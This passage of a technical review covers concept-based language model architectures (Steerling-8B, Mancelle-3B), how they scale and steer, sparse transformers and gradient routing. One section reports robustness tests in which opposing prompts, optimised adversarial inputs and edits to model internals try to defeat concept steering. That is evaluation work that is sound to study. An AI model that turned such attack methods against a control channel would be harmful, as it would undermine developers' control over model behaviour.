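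If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares this with the label.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which pushes the residual towards zero. The independence loss penalises the named and discovered parts for varying together, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

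Madsen and colleagues also randomly drop some of the residual during training, so the model can't depend on it, and replace the module's own guesses with the correct labels, always at first and then half of the time. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing out the correct labels completely made the concept vectors match their names much less well, and a judge rated the match about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The researchers still phased out the labels in the last stage of training, when they also limited each token to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts.

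None of these losses keeps the named concepts apart. The module has 33,732 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they have to overlap. By the limit given earlier, each vector's squared overlaps with the others must add up to at least 7.2 on average. Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction", since each concept has its own vector. This solves the problem of finding a concept's direction, but a push along one vector can still affect many other concepts.

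### How the module changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with 10 million to 5 billion parameters, some with the concept module and some without. They followed four measures as training compute grew:

- *Concept loss*: how well the module detects the labelled concepts in new text. Lower is better.
- *Independence loss*: how much the named and discovered parts vary together. Lower is better.
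- *Concept contribution*: the share of the scores that comes from named and discovered concepts and not from the residual, counting positive and negative contributions by their size.
- *Concept alignment*: a judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes match the concept's name. No loss trains this directly.

They fitted the same curve to each measure:

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

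C is the training compute, e is the value the measure approaches with unlimited compute, and β sets how fast it approaches e. The sign is plus for measures that fall as compute grows and minus for those that rise. For alignment in the diffusion models, e is 3.92 and β is 0.349, so each doubling of compute closes about a fifth of the remaining gap to e.

All four measures improved with compute in both the left-to-right and diffusion models. The curves explained 50% to 73% of the variation between models. The researchers then extended the curves to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep.

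| Measure | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.77 |

These predictions are fairly accurate for such a long extrapolation, but the error in concept contribution is larger than it looks, because the residual's share was 12.4%, about 1.5 times the predicted 8.1%.

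Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, P, times the number of training tokens, D, so the same budget can buy a large model with little text or a small one with a lot. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the two:

m(P,D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

Suppose a measure's remaining gap is 1, with 0.8 of it in the parameter term and 0.2 in the token term, and both exponents are 0.3. Doubling the parameters and halving the tokens keeps compute the same and shrinks the gap to about 0.90. If the shares were reversed, the same change would widen the gap to about 1.15.

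This version explained 62% to 94% of the variation, compared with 49% to 75% for compute alone. Some of that rise is automatic because the curve has five adjustable constants instead of three. Concept detection and the separation of named from discovered concepts improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more tokens. Guide Labs suggests that a larger model has more room for the concepts, and that more text makes the meaning of each concept clearer.

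### How far to trust the scaling laws

The number of named concepts stayed fixed as model width grew from 320 to 3,840 across the sweep, so the number of named concepts per dimension fell from about 105 to 9. Unsurprisingly, a larger model handles the same list better. A list that grows with the model is harder to handle, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts.

Madsen and colleagues describe their models as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for models with the concept module differ by a factor of 31. Only Steerling-8B extends the range much further. The range is too narrow for the curves to show where the measures level off. Alignment approaches 3.92 in the diffusion models and 5, the top of the scale, in the left-to-right ones.

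The one large run improved much less smoothly than the laws suggest. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining, then fell to 3.73 over hundreds of billions more tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had reached about 3.7 on at most 30 billion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues blame their schedule, which by then was blanking out most of the text and relying less on the correct labels. Further training with a gentler schedule and a revised independence loss brought the loss down again. In this run, the training recipe mattered at least as much as the amount of text.

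These measures have limits. Concept contribution includes the discovered concepts, which have no names, so it could reach 100% even if the named concepts contributed nothing. The independence loss would also fall if the named part got smaller. The improvement in detection may depend on the score used. Ismail and colleagues had found that detection stayed flat across three model sizes under a different score, which measured only whether chunks with a concept ranked above chunks without it.

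### What the module costs

At each compute budget, Madsen and colleagues compared the best loss they could reach with and without the module. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays constant as scale increases.

Their fits suggest that the gap was shrinking. For the left-to-right models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For the diffusion models, the powers were −0.053 and −0.072. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, which start at a disadvantage that fades with size because the concept module makes up 89% of their parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The fits also imply that with unlimited compute, models with the module would be better than those without it by about 0.7 in both families. That seems very unlikely, which suggests that the fits can't be extrapolated far beyond the data.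 It is fair to conclude that the penalty didn't grow over the range they tested.

There is no comparable 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so we can't directly measure how much the module worsened Steerling-8B's performance. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models with the module.

Madsen and colleagues instead compare it with other open models on seven standard tests. The last column here leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

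| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average, all seven tests (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

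Steerling-8B did well for its compute, but it leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K and comes last without it. Its GSM8K score rose from 14% to 44% in the last stage of training, after the researchers added more mathematics to the data. The models also differ in data and design, so the table can't show how much the concept module reduces performance, and none of them is recent.

### Does it make steering more precise?

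The four measures test whether the module works as designed, and none of them involves steering the model. A module that works as designed might make steering easier, but a model could score well on all four and still respond badly to steering.

The steering method is also less novel than the architecture. Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's vector K_i to length 1 and add a multiple of it to the residual stream, rather than raising the concept's activation in the module. They do this at every layer from a chosen one onwards and at every position that is still blank. This is the ordinary steering equation, with a vector learned during training instead of fitted afterwards. The exact contributions in the module don't predict how the remaining layers transform the added vector.

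They set the strength separately for each concept so that, if the push went straight to the scoring step, the largest rise in any token's score would equal a fixed target. In the two-word example, each unit of strength along the Paris direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) raises the score of "Eiffel" by 4/3, so a target of 2 gives a strength of 1.5. A concept whose vector has less effect on the scores therefore gets a stronger push.

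*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the earliest test, which used 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. One prompt was a neutral opening about things to know before you start, which the model could continue in any direction. A Mistral model scored the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2. Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 random concepts with a single fixed prompt and added a comparison with prompting, which meant putting the concept's name and description before the text.

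| Test | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
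| Madsen and colleagues, final model | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Nguyen compared steering only with the unsteered model, which is very easy to beat because it almost never mentions a random concept. Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but its text was worse and it lost overall. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they steered ordinary models.

The harmonic means are also calculated in a way that gives higher scores than AxBench's method. They combine the average concept score with the average quality score, so an answer that has the concept but reads badly and one that reads well but lacks the concept can offset each other. When Madsen and colleagues instead calculated the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged, the pretrained model's score fell from 1.020 to 0.843 and the final model's from 1.148 to 0.963. These figures still can't be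 compared with AxBench scores, because the prompts only ask the model to continue a text.

The pretrained model's failures are the most informative result, because they show that good scores for concept loss, alignment and contribution don't guarantee that a model can be steered. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module's activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. They associate the problem with rarer concepts and attribute it to the absence of injected vectors during the model's training. Between the pretrained and final models, concept loss stayed at 0.002, alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77 and contribution from 0.851 to 0.876. Only the independence loss changed much.

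### Training the model to respond to steering

To remedy this, Madsen and colleagues steered the model during training. They made a dataset of about 400 million tokens, each labelled with the concepts it expresses. They then injected a concept's vector at those tokens and added two losses. One trains the module to activate the injected concept, and the other trains the model to give more probability to words typical of that concept. The second loss is 3.0 when those words have a combined probability of 5%, and 1.6 when they have 20%. They made four passes through the dataset, early in the last stage of training.

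To measure the effect of the steering practice, they ran a shorter version of that last stage with and without it. The harmonic mean was 1.189 with the practice and 1.088 without it, and accuracy on general tests barely changed. Nearly all the gain came from better text quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The pretrained model's harmonic mean was 1.020, so ordinary further training on better data also produced some of the total improvement.

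This is good evidence that training can make a model handle steering better. It is weaker evidence for the concept module, since researchers could also train an ordinary model while injecting fitted vectors. The final model's score of 1.148 is about level with the 1.156 that prompting achieved earlier, but Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the final model, and prompting may have improved too.

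The steering tests also don't compare the built-in vectors with a difference-in-means vector or a trained vector, either in Steerling-8B or in an ordinary model. They don't cover prompts that work against the concept or measure how steering affects the model's other abilities. They also don't cover several model sizes, so the scaling laws don't directly show whether larger models of this kind are easier to steer.

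All of this evidence comes from the company that built the model and has a commercial interest in the approach. No independent group seems to have replicated the results yet. A Mistral model was also used for most of the steps, including writing the tags, naming the concepts, and judging alignment and steering, so any quirk in how it handles a concept would affect both the labels and the scores.

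Much of the material for a better test already exists, because the scaling sweep includes models with and without the module that share a backbone and data source and have closely matching compute budgets. Researchers could fit the best available vectors to both kinds of model, also test the built-in vectors in the models that have them, and compare the results at several sizes with equal damage to unrelated text. If the fitted vectors worked as well in the ordinary models as the built-in ones did in the matching models, the module would make predictions easier to trace without making steering more precise.

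## Training a model with a separate control input

In Steerling-8B, the named concepts sit near the end of the model, just before it scores the next token. Conditional pretraining instead supplies them at the start. The model trains on text with labels that describe it, and a user steers the finished model by choosing the label. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, to receive its labels through a control channel separate from the text.

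### Labels in the same stream as the text

In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, putting a code in front of each training sequence to mark its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. The model continued "A knife" as a frightening scene after the code for horror stories, and as a satisfied customer's product review after the code for reviews. Users could also make up a web address to set a topic or a date. There were only about 50 main codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) looked for codes to match seven topics and found them for five, but not for the military or space.

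In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to score each sentence in the training text for offensive content, then put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but users could ask it for text that follows a good tag. In a model with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The researchers also applied the method to leaks of personal information and badly formatted computer code.

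Another experiment tested whether tags work as well when they are introduced late in training. Some models trained on ordinary text for the first 50% or 90% of the run and trained with tags only after that. On personal information, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for tags in the second half and 0.0023 for tags in the last tenth. But the model with tags throughout also trained on two to ten times as many of them, so the difference may come from the number of tags rather than how early they were introduced.

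In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. (This is a different Gao from the one who trained SAEs on GPT-4.) Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched one trained without addresses on ten standard tests after a third less text. Putting a trivia website's address before the question raised the model's accuracy on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Over all ten tests, a suitable address added only half a percentage point. Training with addresses improved general performance at all four sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but these steering tests used only the 1.6-billion-parameter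 model.

Training with labels can also make models worse at inferring the topic from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) finds this using artificial languages with a known hidden structure, though the models catch up when the prompt is longer. They probably do worse on short prompts because a model that usually receives the topic gets less practice at inferring it.

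### Where Mancelle-3B gets its labels

Developers who pick labels by hand have to do it before training, and they have to retrain the model if they later want to steer something else. Castillo and colleagues wanted a broad vocabulary that they didn't have to choose themselves, so they took one from an SAE.

The researchers cut about 54 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of roughly 256 tokens. They ran each segment on its own through Google's Gemma 3 4B and its SAE, and counted a feature as active if it was active on any token in the segment. Each segment had more than 1,000 active features on average, many of them redundant or uninterpretable. A language model reviewed the features and kept 16,261 of the 65,536. The researchers checked 150 of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 80%.

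They then grouped features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the training text without making more than 100 active in a typical segment. This left 844 units covering 7,208 features. Each segment's label lists some units that are present, strongest first, and some that are absent. The number of each varies randomly up to 48 so that the model doesn't come to depend on a particular label length.

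The vocabulary can only contain distinctions that Gemma and its SAE already make, and the selection step removed more than half of the features that had passed review. A user who wants a concept outside the 844 units has to approximate it with a combination of them. This may work for a subject such as mortgages, but probably not for the narrowest targets, such as a specific word.

### An input that the text cannot write to

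Mancelle-3B has an encoder that reads the units and a decoder of equal depth and width that writes the text. Each decoder layer has an extra attention step, called cross-attention, that reads the encoder's output instead of the earlier text. Nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so the prompt cannot change how the encoder represents the units.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = L_text + 0.1 × L_units

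L_text is the ordinary next-token loss, except that the decoder also receives the label for the current segment. L_units trains the decoder to predict which units will be active in the next segment. In normal use nobody supplies labels, so after each segment (about two sentences in a conversation) the model turns its own predictions into the label for the next one.

To steer, the user blends these predictions with a list of units for the wanted concept. The strength ranges from 0, where the model uses only its own predictions, to 6, where it uses only the user's list. The claim that the text can't write to the channel needs qualifying, because text affects the model's predictions, which become part of the next label at any strength below 6. It still can't alter the encoder directly. Castillo and colleagues recognise this weakness but expect that an attacker would need access to the model's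 internals to exploit it.

There are two main ways to obtain the list. The first computes a difference in means from AxBench's examples for the concept, using units instead of raw activations. The second needs only a one-sentence description of the concept, which it matches to the units' own descriptions. The resulting list is almost unrelated to the one from the examples (cosine similarity 0.03), but a small correction, trained once on other concepts, raises the similarity to 0.41. The second method handles negation badly. When the researchers described something the model should avoid, the model wrote more about it. Reversing the sign of a list fitted to examples worked much better.

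The researchers also cut the training text at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled what came next, so a passage about tax law might continue with one about volcanoes. After a cut, the earlier text doesn't help to predict the next segment, but the label does. The label's absent units then come from the segment that originally followed, so in this example they would include units related to tax.

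### Why the model learns to use the labels

Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F its label. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y for someone who knows C. No model that ignores the label can have an average loss per segment below H(Y|C), while a model that uses it can get down to H(Y|C,F). The difference is the information that the label carries about the next segment and the context doesn't:

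I(Y;F|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F)

During training, the model's reward for using the control channel is at most the information the label adds to the context. If the context already revealed everything in the label, that reward would be zero.

For example, suppose that all text comes from Reddit or Wikipedia, and that a certain word has a probability of 0.20 in Reddit text and 0.02 in Wikipedia text. An ordinary model has to judge the source from the context. If r is its belief that the source is Reddit, it gives the word a probability of

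0.20r + 0.02(1 − r)

This is 0.038 at r = 0.1 and 0.182 at r = 0.9. A few chatty sentences in the prompt could move the model from the first value to the second. A model that receives the label "Wikipedia" and has learned to rely on it gives 0.02 in both cases.

The same example shows why the cuts help. The label removes about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about whether this word comes next if the context leaves both sources equally likely, but only about 0.02 bits if the context already makes Reddit 90% likely. A few paragraphs into a normal document, the source is usually obvious and the label adds little, but a cut makes the context misleading, so the label matters again.

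The proof concerns the lowest possible loss, so it doesn't show how close a real model gets to that minimum, or what happens when a user supplies a label unlike any in training. It also implies that the labels don't improve predictions in normal use, because the model derives them from the context and they add no information.

The cuts seem to have helped only a little. When Castillo and colleagues trained models of about 400 million parameters with and without them, steering at full strength was 12.2% stronger with the cuts and equally fluent. The two versions resisted opposing prompts about equally well, though the researchers suspect this is because models so small follow any instruction poorly.

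### Steering without opposing text

The 3B tests use 100 AxBench concepts with ten instructions each. A language model judged the answers on AxBench's three scores. For methods with an adjustable strength, the results use the strength that gave the highest concept score.

| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Units from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
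| Mancelle-3B | Units from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Difference in means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting, after fine-tuning on steered answers | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompting | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

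Pythia is the closest match to Mancelle-3B in pretraining. It saw about 300 billion tokens, while Mancelle-3B saw about 500 billion, counting repeated passes over its 54 billion. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia because it has no version that follows instructions. None of the methods that leave Pythia's pretraining and fine-tuning unchanged performs nearly as well as Mancelle-3B. One of them, difference in means, scores 1.11 for the concept, but by then the text is gibberish.

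Mancelle-3B loses this advantage when Pythia is fine-tuned further. Mancelle-3B's own fine-tuning data includes 361,018 conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini answered an ordinary question in terms of an unrelated concept. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia on these conversations, adding an instruction that named the concept to each prompt, and it then beat Mancelle-3B on all three scores. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia, because it received the same kind of instruction in training and in the test. Mancelle-3B's labels came from the answers in training, but from examples or descriptions in the test. Even so, an ordinary pretrained model can evidently learn to express a concept on request this well from fine-tuning alone. Mancelle-3B learned from the same conversations, so its score isn't due only to its pretraining.

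Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B each trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. With prompting, their concept scores are within the margin of error of Mancelle-3B's, but their answers are better. The harmonic means of their instruction and fluency scores are 1.70 and 1.62, compared with 1.19 for Mancelle-3B. Most of the gap with Qwen exists before steering or prompting, when Mancelle-3B scores 1.33 and Qwen scores 1.77. Steering lowers Mancelle-3B's score by 0.14, while prompting lowers Qwen's by 0.07.

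The choice of baselines favors the new model. The researchers tested only two kinds of vector, the difference in means and a linear probe, and added them at one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model. Vectors trained with a preference loss or added only to the prompt might have closed much of the gap on Qwen.

The concept does not increase evenly with strength. Mancelle-3B's concept score hardly changes between strengths of 0 and 2 (0.27 to 0.29), then rises to 0.37 at 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Raising the strength therefore noticeably increases the concept only in the upper half of the scale. The text stays readable at every strength, unlike with the difference in means.

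A readable answer isn't always useful. When the model was steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it wrote about liquidity premiums and compared the beef to a blue-chip stock. This wouldn't lower the instruction score, because the answer is on topic. The judge's scores are also a rough measure. Three people rated 150 answers, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.62 for concept, 0.43 for fluency and 0.30 for instruction. The people agreed with one another about as little as they agreed with the judge.

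### The matched models at 400 million parameters

Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM3 differ from Mancelle-3B in data and training as well as architecture. To test the architecture more cleanly, Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M (412 million parameters) and an ordinary model (399 million) on the same data with the same recipe. A second ordinary model (286 million) has the same decoder as Mancelle-400M but no encoder or cross-attention.

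| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M | Units from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Mancelle-400M | Units from a description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary, 399M | Difference in means | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, 399M | LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary, 399M | Prompting | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary, 286M | LoRA | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
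| Ordinary, 286M | Prompting | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

At equal size, the model with the channel expresses the concept about twice as strongly as the ordinary model does with prompting, and its answers are almost as good. This is the best evidence so far that a change to pretraining can make a model easier to steer, since the two models hardly differ in size or data.

But the comparison leaves out the method that did best at 3 billion parameters. The ordinary 400M models apparently saw the steered conversations in fine-tuning without the concept named in the prompt, so they could learn only that answers are sometimes odd. Naming the concept in the prompt raised Pythia's score from 0.45 to 1.61. If it had a similar effect here, the ordinary model would match or overtake Mancelle-400M on the concept score. Cutting documents may also have put the ordinary models at a disadvantage, because the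 researchers found that it made such models slightly harder to steer.

The two Mancelle models don't show how the benefit changes with scale. The smaller one has a higher concept score (1.51 against 1.31) but lower instruction and fluency scores. It also has 2,074 units, while the larger has 844 because the researchers added the unit-selection step later, so the models differ in more than size.

### When the prompt works against the control

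The stronger argument for a separate channel is that it should keep working when the text steers the model away from the concept. Castillo and colleagues added text to the user's request that was meant to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent. They tested 50 concepts, with each method set to the strength that had best balanced expressing the concept and staying fluent.

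| Model | Method | Concept before | Concept after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Units from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | Units from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting, after fine-tuning on steered answers | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Difference in means | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
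| SmolLM3-3B | Prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

An unsteered answer scores about 0.28 on these concepts by chance, so the opposing text cancels nearly all of the effect of prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3. Their answers also become slightly more fluent. We'd expect this when the instruction and the counter-instruction come through the same input and the model follows instructions well.

Mancelle-3B keeps the largest share of its score, but the fine-tuned Pythia has the highest score after the attack, even though its only control is an instruction in the prompt. Mancelle-3B loses less than the fine-tuned Pythia against stronger opponents. Against text from an opponent trained to defeat each concept, Mancelle-3B lost 2 of its 37 successfully steered concepts and the fine-tuned Pythia lost 21 of 47. Against inputs optimised with full access to the model and not limited to real words, Mancelle-3B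 kept 81% of its score and ended at 1.06, while the fine-tuned Pythia ended at 0.56, about a third of its starting score.

Fine-tuning can therefore give an ordinary model strong control that holds up under moderate opposition, and the channel adds most against a determined opponent. All the Mancelle-3B figures come from strength 6, where the user's list completely replaces the model's own predictions. At lower strengths, the text can still influence the output through those predictions, and these tests don't cover that.

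Text can't change a steering vector either, which is probably why the difference-in-means vector held up on Qwen. The prompt-only vector also held up far better than prompting when the user asked Qwen2.5-32B to avoid the concept. Robustness to opposing text therefore doesn't by itself require new pretraining. Mancelle-3B adds a control that is robust and fairly strong while keeping the answer readable, but nobody has yet compared it with the better-fitted vectors on robustness, strength and readability together.

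### What the channel costs

The Mancelle models do worse than ordinary ones on most standard tests. The first three columns show results on multiple-choice tests of easy school science, hard school science and general knowledge, and the last shows results on a coding test. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Science, easy | Science, hard | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
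| Mancelle-3B | 55.0 | 42.4 | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 59.6 | 41.4 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.2 | 75.2 | 57.0 | 68.9 |
| Mancelle-400M | 23.4 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary, 399M | 35.8 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary, 286M | 37.4 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 11.0 |

Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle-3B's small deficit against Pythia to its training data, which it went through nearly ten times. That doesn't explain the results at 400 million parameters, because all three models there trained on the same text with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M scores no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests, and worse than an ordinary model with the same decoder and 126 million fewer parameters.

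The multiple-choice format may be part of the problem, since earlier versions of Mancelle-3B often had the knowledge to answer a question but couldn't pick the right letter, and the researchers added training data to fix this. But the format wouldn't explain the coding scores. The decoder may also learn to rely on its labels and then do badly when its own predictions of them are poor. An earlier version of Mancelle-3B scored 92.2% on the general knowledge test when the researchers gave it labels computed from the correct answers. Those labels leak the answers, so the score doesn't measure knowledge, but it does show how closely the decoder can follow its labels.

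Labelling the text also takes a lot of computing. For Mancelle-3B it took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the model reused the same 54 billion tokens so many times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining. Developers with plenty of data normally use most of it only once, so their share would be close to this higher figure. They would also need a finished language model with a good SAE before they could start.

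The channel gives no special protection against someone who can edit the model's internals. The researchers subtracted each concept's direction from the residual stream as strongly as they could while keeping at least 80% of the earlier fluency. This removed 39% of the concept score from Mancelle-3B, about the same as from LoRA (35% to 43%). It removed 51% to 65% from the difference in means, but only 10% to 16% from prompting. Mancelle-3B also has learned vectors for each input token that feed directly into 14 of its layers. When an attacker could set these freely, the concept score fell from 1.44 to 0.42. Anyone who has the weights can do this, so the channel's robustness is most useful to a developer who keeps the weights private and lets outsiders supply only text.

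## Changing training to organise an ordinary model's internals

Steerling-8B and Mancelle-3B both needed a long list of concepts and labels for all their training text. Developers can also change how an ordinary model trains without building such a list. They can give the model fewer connections, restrict which weights learn from certain text, or steer the model during fine-tuning so that it doesn't pick up an unwanted trait.

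### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary model, a neuron can read from every coordinate of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many coordinates. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training small transformers on Python code with most of the connections removed. (Gao also led the SAE study on GPT-4.) After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't read a concept spread over hundreds of coordinates, which favours keeping each concept in a few places.

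They judged the result by the size of the model's circuits, the parts of the network that a particular task needs. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons, attention channels and links to the residual stream that could reach a loss of 0.15, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer, with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect the parts in this set.

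Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

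These results show that sparse models are easier to inspect, but the study's only test of control is small. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned maps that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a push on the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second push, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They picked both coordinates by hand, didn't compare the pushes with a difference-in-means vector, and didn't measure whether they damaged the model's output on other text.

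### What size adds to a sparse model

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. For example, spreading 10,000 nonzero weights over 2,000 neurons instead of 1,000 reduces the average from ten per neuron to five. The wider model also has more possible connections among which to place those weights.

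This supports both explanations, but scale helps here only because the training has changed. Widening an ordinary model also gives each neuron more connections. More training text didn't help the sparse models in the same way, since it improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger. In Guide Labs' models, however, more text was what improved the match between concept vectors and their names.

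Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a hundredth of the size of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip, but they can't take advantage of scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both the size limit and the extra computing as obstacles.

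Later work has mostly studied small sparse models more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each be explained separately, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cautions that a different method of finding circuits can lead to different conclusions.

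Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained image models, and their circuits were slightly larger than the original model's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. This suggests that the weights have to be sparse while the model is learning. But these were image models, and the pruning removed a much smaller share of the weights than Gao and colleagues' 999 in 1,000.

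### Confining what a model learns to chosen weights

Gradient routing leaves the number of connections alone and controls which of them learn from which text. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would lower the loss, and all the weights move accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

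new weight = old weight − η · m · g

Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if the text may change this weight and 0 if not. Suppose two weights are both 1, their gradients are 2 and 3, and η is 0.1. Ordinary training changes them to 0.8 and 0.7. With masks of 1 and 0, they become 0.8 and 1. The model still uses both weights to make predictions, so the mask affects only what it learns.

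Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their version blocks gradients at chosen activations instead of at the weights. In one experiment, they pretrained a model with 303 million parameters and reserved the first coordinate of the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18, for California. Wherever the next word was "California", the gradient could pass through only that coordinate in those layers. After training, adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California. The steering vector is (1, 0, 0, …), so it doesn't have to be fitted after training.

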